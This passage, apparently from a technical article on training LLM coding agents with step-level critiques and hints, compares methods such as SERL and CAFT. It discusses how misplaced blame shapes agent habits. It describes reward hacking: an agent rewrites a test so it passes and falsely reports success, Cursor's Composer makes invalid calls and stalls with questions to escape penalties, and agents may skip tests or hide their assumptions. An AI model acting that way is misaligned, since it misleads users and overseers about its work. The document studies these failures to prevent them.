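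The next experiments used two forms of self-distillation with hints drawn from the correct repairs. After training with π-Distill, which samples attempts with the hint in view, the agent got about 35% right, compared with 38.5% before training. It learned to submit its work in nearly every episode, often too early. OPSD, which samples without the hint, made the agent's choices extremely narrow and made it worse at ending episodes. None of the six OPSD settings tested improved on GRPO.

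The design probably explains much of this. The hint was at the start of the prompt, and in the main runs the training procedure summed the divergence over every token the agent wrote, then subtracted a multiple of that sum from the attempt's reward.

A long attempt can therefore get a large penalty even if the hint changes little at each token. If the average divergence is 0.01 per token, an attempt of 5,000 tokens accumulates a divergence of 50, and one of 10,000 accumulates 100. With OPSD's multiplier of 0.02, the penalties are 1 and 2, while a correct repair earns a reward of 1. GRPO would then favour short attempts over correct ones.

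The study is strong evidence against distilling a whole trajectory in this way. It is weaker evidence against HINT-SD, which limits both the hint and the loss to a few steps. The two papers partly agree, since SDPO fell slightly below GRPO on BFCL v3. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence isn't enough, because π-Distill used the forward direction and still failed.

Weighting whole steps worked better. For each attempt that compiled, a judge given the correct repair scored every step from 0 to 1. Training then gave the highest-scoring steps the most credit in good attempts and the lowest-scoring steps the most blame in bad ones. Correct repairs rose from 48% to 53%, and the average number of steps fell from 23.5 to 17.0.

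For a bad attempt, the multiplier is roughly 2 minus the ratio of the step's score to the average score. Suppose the average in the date fix is 0.5, the rewritten test at step 22 scores 0.1, and the full test run at step 31 scores 0.9. Their multipliers are 1.8 and 0.2, so the advantage of −0.375 becomes −0.675 for the rewritten test and −0.075 for the test run. This is better than blaming every step equally, but training still slightly discourages the test run.

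### Letting the reward set the direction

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, use hints in a similar way, to change the size of the reward's push instead of its direction. Their method, SERL, compares the probability of each token in an action with and without feedback. If A is the GRPO advantage, it multiplies A by

$$w = \text{clip}\left(\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)^{\operatorname{sgn}(A)},\ w_{\min},\ w_{\max}\right)$$

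Here sgn(A) is +1 for a positive advantage and −1 for a negative one. In the first missing-tool example, q/p for find_file is 0.05/0.70, or about 0.07. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, the weight is 0.8 in a successful episode and 1.2 in a failed one. Training therefore rewards the bad call less after a success and penalizes it more after a failure.

This protects training from misleading hints but also limits how much good ones can help. In a successful episode with an advantage of 0.625, the call to the missing tool still gets +0.5, but SERL includes a small distillation loss on the agent's actions that can counteract this.

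The researchers also compared what the model should see when it reassesses an action. They tried five sources:

- the environment's immediate response to the action
- the next observation
- the rest of the episode
- a successful attempt at the same task
- the episode up to that point

They attached this feedback either to every step or to groups of steps in which the agent faced nearly the same situation. Feedback that was closely tied to the action and placed where the situation changed meaningfully worked better than longer or more revealing information.

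A more informative hint can hurt training because the agent won't have that information later. If a hint at step 6 names the correct time zone, training makes the agent more likely to guess that time zone, which may be wrong in the next project. A hint to read the configuration file teaches a habit that remains useful. This is a good reason to rewrite a critique such as "it should have been UTC" before using it as a hint.

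With the environment's immediate response as feedback, SERL reached 90.0% success on ALFWorld and 80.1% on WebShop, compared with 75.3% and 64.1% for GRPO. HGPO, which assigns step credit by comparing attempts and needs no feedback text, came closer to SERL, with 85.8% and 77.8%. None of the five feedback sources was a critique, so the comparison supports using specific remarks about single actions only by analogy.

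### The critique as training text

A developer can also train the model to write the critique, without using rewards or hints. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such method, CAFT. A larger expert model reviews every action in the agent's trajectories and, for each mistake, writes a critique and the action the agent should have taken.

CAFT keeps the mistake in the conversation and adds a message that the last action was wrong and needs an explanation and a correction. It then uses ordinary next-word prediction to train the agent to write the critique followed by the corrected action. For actions the expert approved, the agent trains on its own original output, with a tenth of the weight. The agent receives no critiques when people later use it.

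For the date fix, one training example would contain the conversation through step 22, where the agent rewrote the test, followed by a message that this was wrong. The training target might be "I changed the test instead of fixing the bug", followed by a command to restore the test. The critique still has to be placed, because the message must follow the right step.

Zeng and colleagues tested CAFT with four agents on WebShop and on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In all eight combinations, CAFT beat training on the corrected actions alone, by 8.4 percentage points on average. Without one model's WebShop result, which rose from 31.6% to 58.9%, the average gain is 5.6 points.

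When both versions kept the mistake in view, training on the critiques alone beat training on the corrections alone in all eight combinations, by an average of 5.0 points. This happened even though the agents trained on critiques never saw a corrected action for those mistakes. Explaining a mistake seems to help an agent avoid it. Another possible reason is that the loss adds up over tokens, so a critique longer than the corrected action would give the mistake more weight in training.

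Song and colleagues tested a related idea outside agent tasks. They trained a model to predict the judge's critique as well as to earn its usual reward. This also beat ordinary GRPO, and the model could criticize and revise its own answers when no judge was available.

The expert that wrote CAFT's critiques could see the correct actions, the user's hidden instructions and the criteria for success, which the agent couldn't. When the expert didn't have this information, CAFT's success on the customer-service tasks fell by an average of 7.5 points across the three smaller agents. For two of them, CAFT then did worse than training on corrected actions from an expert that had the information. Simplifying the expert's detailed instructions mattered much less.

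An agent's user has some of the same private information, since they know what they wanted and whether they got it. But they usually don't know the correct sequence of actions and seldom review every step. Zeng and colleagues suggest training on users' feedback directly, but a model wrote all the critiques in their experiments.

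## What an agent learns when the wrong step is blamed or praised

A judge that assigns half of all complaints to the right step can help or harm an agent, depending on where the other half land. Misplaced complaints scattered across the trajectory mostly slow learning. If they keep landing on one kind of step, the agent learns to avoid that kind of step.

### Why scattered errors cancel out and repeated ones don't

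Let c(s, a) be the misplaced penalty that action a attracts on average in situation s. These penalties push the weights, on average, by

$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, c(s,a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The probabilities of all the possible actions add up to one, so training can't make every action less likely at once. An equal penalty on all of them therefore has no average effect, and subtracting the average penalty c̄(s) leaves the sum unchanged:

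$$-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[c(s,a) - \bar c(s)\big]\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Wrong blame biases what an agent learns only if it falls more on some actions than on others. If a judge occasionally blames step 31 by mistake, regardless of what the agent did there, the errors are noise that averages out. But a judge that blames step 31 because a test failed there teaches the agent to avoid running tests.

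Suppose 1,000 episodes resemble the date fix, with a faulty parser edit at step 14 and a failed test run at step 31, and a critic complains about the edit in each one. The judge correctly assigns 500 of the complaints to step 14. The table compares two possible outcomes for the other 500, and also shows the result of spreading every complaint evenly over all 40 steps instead.

| Step | Misses scattered | 60% of misses on the test run | No placement, spread evenly |
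|---|---|---|---|
| 14: faulty edit | 500 | 500 | 25 |
| 31: test run | 13 | 300 | 25 |
| Each other step | 13 | 5 | 25 |

In the middle column, testing receives 300 penalties. An agent that finishes without testing avoids nearly all of them, because its log contains no failed test for the judge to blame. If the agent runs the tests 80% of the time and each penalty counts as −1, the average push on testing is −0.8 × 0.2 × (0.300 − 0.005), or about −0.05 per critique. In the other two columns, the agent gains nothing by skipping the tests, because whatever it does instead gets the same penalty.

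The 500 correct penalties also discourage faulty edits. Once those edits stop, so do the complaints and the misplaced penalties. But the agent may well stop testing first, because skipping a test is easy and making a correct edit requires knowing how to fix the bug.

### When a biased placement is worse than none

Spreading a critique evenly over all the steps is crude, but like GRPO's uniform credit, it pushes the agent in the right direction on average, and more episodes reduce the noise. More episodes don't reduce the bias that comes from consistently blaming the wrong steps, because the misplaced penalties grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

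Most systems add step penalties to an outcome reward, which gives testing some protection. If testing raises the chance of success by b, a share f of episodes draws a complaint, a share m of the complaints lands on testing, and each penalty has size λ, then training discourages testing when roughly

$$\lambda f m > b$$

For the date bug, five of eight attempts fail, so f is 0.625. With m = 0.3 and λ = 0.375, the left side is 0.07. The agent keeps testing only if testing raises the success rate by more than about seven percentage points. A biased placement is worse than none when the agent loses more from the habits it destroys than it gains from the faults it corrects.

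Research on unreliable checkers of final answers partly supports this division between noise and bias. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with such a checker in terms of J, how much more often the checker accepts right answers than wrong ones. While J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final result, and J = 0.5 doubles the number of training steps needed. When J is negative, training moves towards wrong answers. But a judge of steps can be right on balance and still have the wrong sign for one kind of step, as it does for testing here.

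Real training runs stop long before the errors average out. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong labels, with measurable drops in performance at 20% to 30%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such studies, cites an experiment in which training made a model worse when the judge was at most 81% accurate and better when it was at least 92% accurate. Those thresholds are for judging answers, so they don't translate directly to assigning critiques to the right steps.

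The synthesis also reports that systematic errors behave much like noise when the model can't exploit them. A model tends to exploit the errors it can. For example, when a checker wrongly rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese. An agent wrongly blamed for testing can avoid the blame even more easily, by testing less.

### Experiments that misplace credit on purpose

A few researchers have tested agents trained with credit on the wrong steps. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that mixes credit for the episode with credit for single steps, and adjusts the mixture using a score for how critical each step is. With the scores on the right steps, a small agent succeeded on 96.9% of household tasks in ALFWorld. Success fell to 93.1% with a fixed, equal mixture that ignored the scores, and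 to 88.5% with the scores shuffled among the steps, so randomly placed scores were worse than none. Scattered errors can evidently harm an agent in a training run of ordinary length.

In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared placements more strictly. They trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same batch of customer-service episodes, changing only which steps received each episode's advantage. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure partial success on new tasks.

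| Where the credit went | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Evenly over all steps | 0.563 |
| Steps where the database showed progress | 0.510 |
| Random steps | 0.513 |

Putting credit on steps with visible progress was no better than putting it on random steps, and both did worse than spreading it evenly. In 98% of episodes, all the visible progress came at a single step, usually the final change to the database. But success required a chain of five to eight tool calls, such as looking up the customer and then the order. Crediting any single step left the rest of the chain unrewarded. In a simulation, concentrating credit worked better than spreading it evenly only when the checker could confirm about four-fifths of the necessary steps.

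The comparison covered a single training update, because after that each copy would have collected different episodes. It also used progress signals, which provide less information than a good critique. Still, a critique that mentions three steps out of 40 leaves most of the work without comment, which is a reason to add its penalties to the outcome reward instead of replacing the reward with them.

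*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* reports the closest experiment to the lost test run. It uses a general-purpose model to score each step for progress. An untrained shopping agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average, compared with 0.46 for searches. Each low score may have been fair. But when training compared every step with all the others, purchases fell from 39 to 23 per 128 episodes within three training iterations, even though the agent can't complete the task without buying something.

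The researchers fixed this by comparing each purchase only with other purchases, and the decline did not occur. This was a short pilot run, but the remedy suits the date fix. Subtracting the average penalty for test runs from every test run would remove the bias against testing. But if "rewrites a test" were its own category and every instance drew the same penalty, the subtraction would also erase a valid complaint. To prevent that, a developer would have to group test edits with other edits.

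Crediting steps that only look harmless can also backfire. The same paper tested a simple rule for ALFWorld that gave a score of 1 to any valid step that had an effect and wasn't a repeat, and 0 to all others. Agents learned to look around and check their inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. In a single run of each method, they solved 11.7% of validation tasks after 60 iterations, compared with 32.0% under plain GRPO.

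### Blame for finding the fault or admitting it

Methods that assign credit without a judge can, like judges, blame the step where a failure shows rather than the step that caused it. *My FAULT* (2026) examined 300 failed trajectories in which a judge had named the decisive step. GiGPO, which assigns credit by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation, put its largest penalty on that step in 21 of them. Usually the penalty fell several steps later. The paper's own method, which penalizes only steps cited in verified diagnoses, matched the judge in 82. The judge may have been wrong in some cases.

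The same error can occur within a step. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent invents a customer's details and uses them in a search, which returns "user not found". A model given only this reply put most of the correction on the invented details. When it was also given a diagnosis of the whole episode, the correction moved to the choice of search tool. These results show that blame falls on symptoms. The claim that agents then run fewer tests is an inference, supported mainly by the shopping agent that learned to buy less.

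A related error is to penalize the sentence that admits a mistake instead of the mistake itself. Suppose the agent writes "I'll assume UTC" at step 6, and training penalizes that sentence. The agent can avoid the penalty by reading the configuration, or by making the same assumption without mentioning it. The second option is less work, and it makes the next unchecked assumption harder to find.

Final reports carry the same risk. If the agent honestly reports that two tests still fail and the user replies "this is useless", a judge that assigns the criticism to the report discourages honesty. It is safer to assign the criticism to the failed repair and credit the disclosure separately. Researchers have found that penalizing a model's stated intentions can teach it to hide them, but extending that finding to agents' reports about their work is an inference.

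### Praise for a mistake that a later step repaired

Suppose that in one attempt at the date fix, the agent guesses the time zone at step 6, notices the failed tests, and corrects the guess at step 32, so the attempt succeeds. GRPO gives the guess and the correction the same advantage of 0.625.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, address this in search agents that can stop and ask for feedback on their work. The agent usually asks after it has gone wrong, so the request marks a rough boundary between mistake and repair. If A is the advantage of a successful attempt, g is how much more often attempts that asked for feedback succeeded, up to a limit, and λ sets the strength, the new advantages are

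$$\tilde A = \begin{cases} \max(A - \lambda g,\ 0) & \text{before the request} \\ A & \text{at the request} \\ A + \lambda g & \text{after the request} \end{cases}$$

With A = 0.625 and λg = 0.2, the steps before the request get 0.425 and those after it get 0.825. On seven question-answering benchmarks, this change alone raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 49.7% to 51.2%.

The correction is deliberately mild. It can reduce the credit for steps before the request to zero but not below, so training often still rewards the mistake a little. It also takes credit away from sound early steps. The gain suggests that giving every step the same credit limits agents' performance. It does not show that agents learn to make mistakes so they can repair them, although rewarding dramatic recoveries could plausibly teach that.

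### Sound steps in failed episodes

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how labels based on continuations reward wrong steps that the model later corrects and penalize correct steps when later reasoning fails. Jung and colleagues note that GRPO makes the same errors when it credits or blames whole episodes, but that credit from successful episodes can offset the blame over time.

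Critiques placed on specific steps may lack this counterweight, because people probably write more often when something has gone wrong. A test run may then be blamed when it reveals a failure but not praised when it prevents one. This is an inference, which a developer could check by counting how often users mention a sound step in an episode that went well.

*DRACO* limits the damage by only redistributing an episode's total advantage among its steps. No step's advantage can have the opposite sign to the episode's, so a misplaced complaint can't cause a good step in a successful episode to be penalized. The same rule prevents the method from rewarding the test run in a failed episode, where the step can at best avoid a penalty.

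### Praise for a report when nobody saw the work

A user who reads only the agent's message at step 38 may reply "great, thanks" to a false claim of success. Assigning that praise to the message rewards the agent for claiming success, and spreading it over the whole episode also rewards the agent for rewriting the test. Comparing the message with the log would show that the claim is false, but the user had no reason to check.

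No experiment described here isolates the effect of blaming or praising the wrong step in agents trained on human critiques, so it remains an inference. The effect should matter more as tasks get longer and users see less of the work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages, and think feedback will then become rarer but clearer because users will judge a complete result. That holds if users inspect the result, but if they read only the agent's summary, their feedback will be about the summary.

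### What Cursor's agent learned from live users

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor describe training the company's coding agent, Composer, on real users' responses. Each cycle takes about five hours and turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, then updates, tests and releases the model. In comparisons with the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The increase in kept edits suggests that the code itself improved, whereas fewer complaints alone could have resulted from more persuasive messages.

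Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so those examples could not bring a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Training kept lowering the probability of other failures but not of these calls, so they became relatively more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as negative examples.

The second gap was that part of the reward depended on the code the agent changed, so a risky edit could be penalized but a question could not. Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Some were presumably useful, but nothing in the reward stopped the trend, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

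In both cases, the agent escaped a penalty by moving to behaviour that the reward didn't cover, though neither case involved assigning a written critique to a step. Skipping the test run at step 31 would have the same effect. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to notice with real users than in a simulation, because users complain when they don't get what they need. But users may take much longer to complain about a skipped test than about a missing edit.

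### Misplaced hints and misplaced penalties

A misplaced hint seems safer than a misplaced penalty. A penalty lowers the probability of the action the agent took, even if that action was sensible. A hint acts only through the difference between the model's predictions with and without it, so an irrelevant hint should change almost nothing.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues report encouraging results from a method in which the agent's own model reviews each finished episode and writes a short diagnosis for each step. About a third of the diagnoses are wrong or empty. The researchers trained the agent with the same diagnoses in three ways. On customer-service tasks for a shop, success rose from 27.2% to 34.9% when the diagnoses served as hints, to 31.4% when they became step rewards, and to 29.1% when the agent imitated the corrections they suggested. The last two figures come from single runs. Turning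 a hint into one reward per step also discards information about which words were wrong, so resistance to bad diagnoses may explain only part of the advantage of hints.

The premise that irrelevant text changes nothing is weaker. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's predictions changed when it saw a worked solution to an unrelated mathematics problem. On problems with images, the change was about a quarter as large as with a relevant solution (0.04 against 0.15). On text problems, it was about half as large (0.09 against 0.19). Part of the change from the unrelated solution came from the format of the prompt.

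Training can improve a model even when the hints it receives are irrelevant to the problem. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) reports that a model's average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.5% when the hints were correct solutions, and to 67.6% when they were solutions to other problems. Much of the benefit may therefore come from drawing out reasoning the model could already do, so improvement after training is not good evidence that the hints were relevant.

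Wrong solutions to the right problem did little harm. In the text experiments by Radevski and colleagues, self-distillation gained 1.95 points whether the solutions were correct or incorrect. But the incorrect solutions were probably close to correct, since they came from problems that the expert model had also solved, and they agreed with the correct ones until near the end. By contrast, a hint on the wrong step of an agent's trajectory can be wrong from its first word.

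Suppose a user has asked for a new date format, and one test still expects the old one. The agent should update the test. It does so with probability 0.80, changes the parser back with probability 0.15 and asks the user with probability 0.05. A judge then wrongly inserts "do not edit tests", and the three probabilities become 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20. These are invented numbers, but the earlier formulas give the push on the correct action:

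| What lands on the step | Push on editing the test |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant hint ("keep the summary short"), which changes 0.80 to 0.79 | −0.01 |
| Penalty of −0.375 | −0.075 |
| "Do not edit tests" | −0.57 |

With equal weight on both kinds of training, the irrelevant hint does about an eighth of the harm of the penalty, and the plausible but wrong hint does about eight times as much. The wrong hint also makes the agent more likely to change the parser back, which undoes what the user asked for.

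The harmful case is probably also the more common one, because a judge placing a complaint about tests will look for a step that edits a test. Its mistakes will therefore tend to be steps where the hint seems to apply. It would help if the hint said when it applies. For example, "Do not change a test just to make it pass" leaves the agent free to update a test whose requirements have changed.

True and relevant text can also mislead. Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed the model a complete successful attempt at the same task as extra information for every step. Success on the customer-service tasks fell from 27.2% to 22.5%, below the untrained agent. They attribute the drop to the model favouring actions that matched the demonstration even when the agent's situation differed. Limiting the loss at each step can't prevent this kind of harm if the same error recurs throughout training.

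### Safeguards for each kind of error

Withholding an update is a remedy for placements that are little better than guesses. If a correct placement brings a gain g and a wrong one does harm h, using it makes sense when the probability q that it is correct satisfies

$$q > \frac{h}{g + h}$$

If a wrong placement does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the judge should be more than two-thirds sure before assigning a critique to a step. Jung and colleagues apply a stricter rule in PROVER, which gives a segment extra credit only if reruns favour it. Cursor's discarded examples suggest a risk in dropping uncertain complaints. An agent could learn to act in ways that make blame hard to place, because unplaced complaints would carry no penalty. Spreading an uncertain complaint over the whole episode removes that incentive.

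When a complaint fits several steps, it helps to ask the critic which one they meant. A question like "Do you mean the parser edit or the change to the test?" takes seconds to answer and prevents the judge from choosing whichever step looks worst. The answer won't establish what caused a failure, because the critic may not know. To avoid rewarding a polished report, the developer can show the critic the changed files and the test results before asking for a verdict.

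An audit catches errors that repeatedly fall on one kind of step. In the worked example, people who checked 100 of the 1,000 placements would find about 50 misses, around 30 of them on test runs. If the misses were scattered, only one or two would be on test runs. The judge's overall accuracy is 50% in both cases, so auditors have to count misses by kind of step. A check that takes less work is to compare the average score of each kind of action before training. In the shopping experiment, that comparison revealed in advance that purchases had low scores.

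Auditors who read only the log can miss what the judge misses. Zhang proves that a text log can fail to determine whether a step's credit is positive or negative. In the proof, two hidden situations produce identical logs, but the same action raises the expected reward by one half in one and lowers it by one half in the other. Auditors therefore need to check some of the sample with reruns or by asking the critic.

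Checking the trained agent for lost habits covers whatever the other safeguards miss. A developer can record how often the agent runs the full test suite, reads the configuration, asks questions and admits failure, then repeat the count on the same tasks after training. With 150 episodes before and 150 after, a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of episodes where the agent runs the full suite would be about twice its standard error. The check should also include what the agent does after a test fails, because it can keep running the tests but stop acting on the results.
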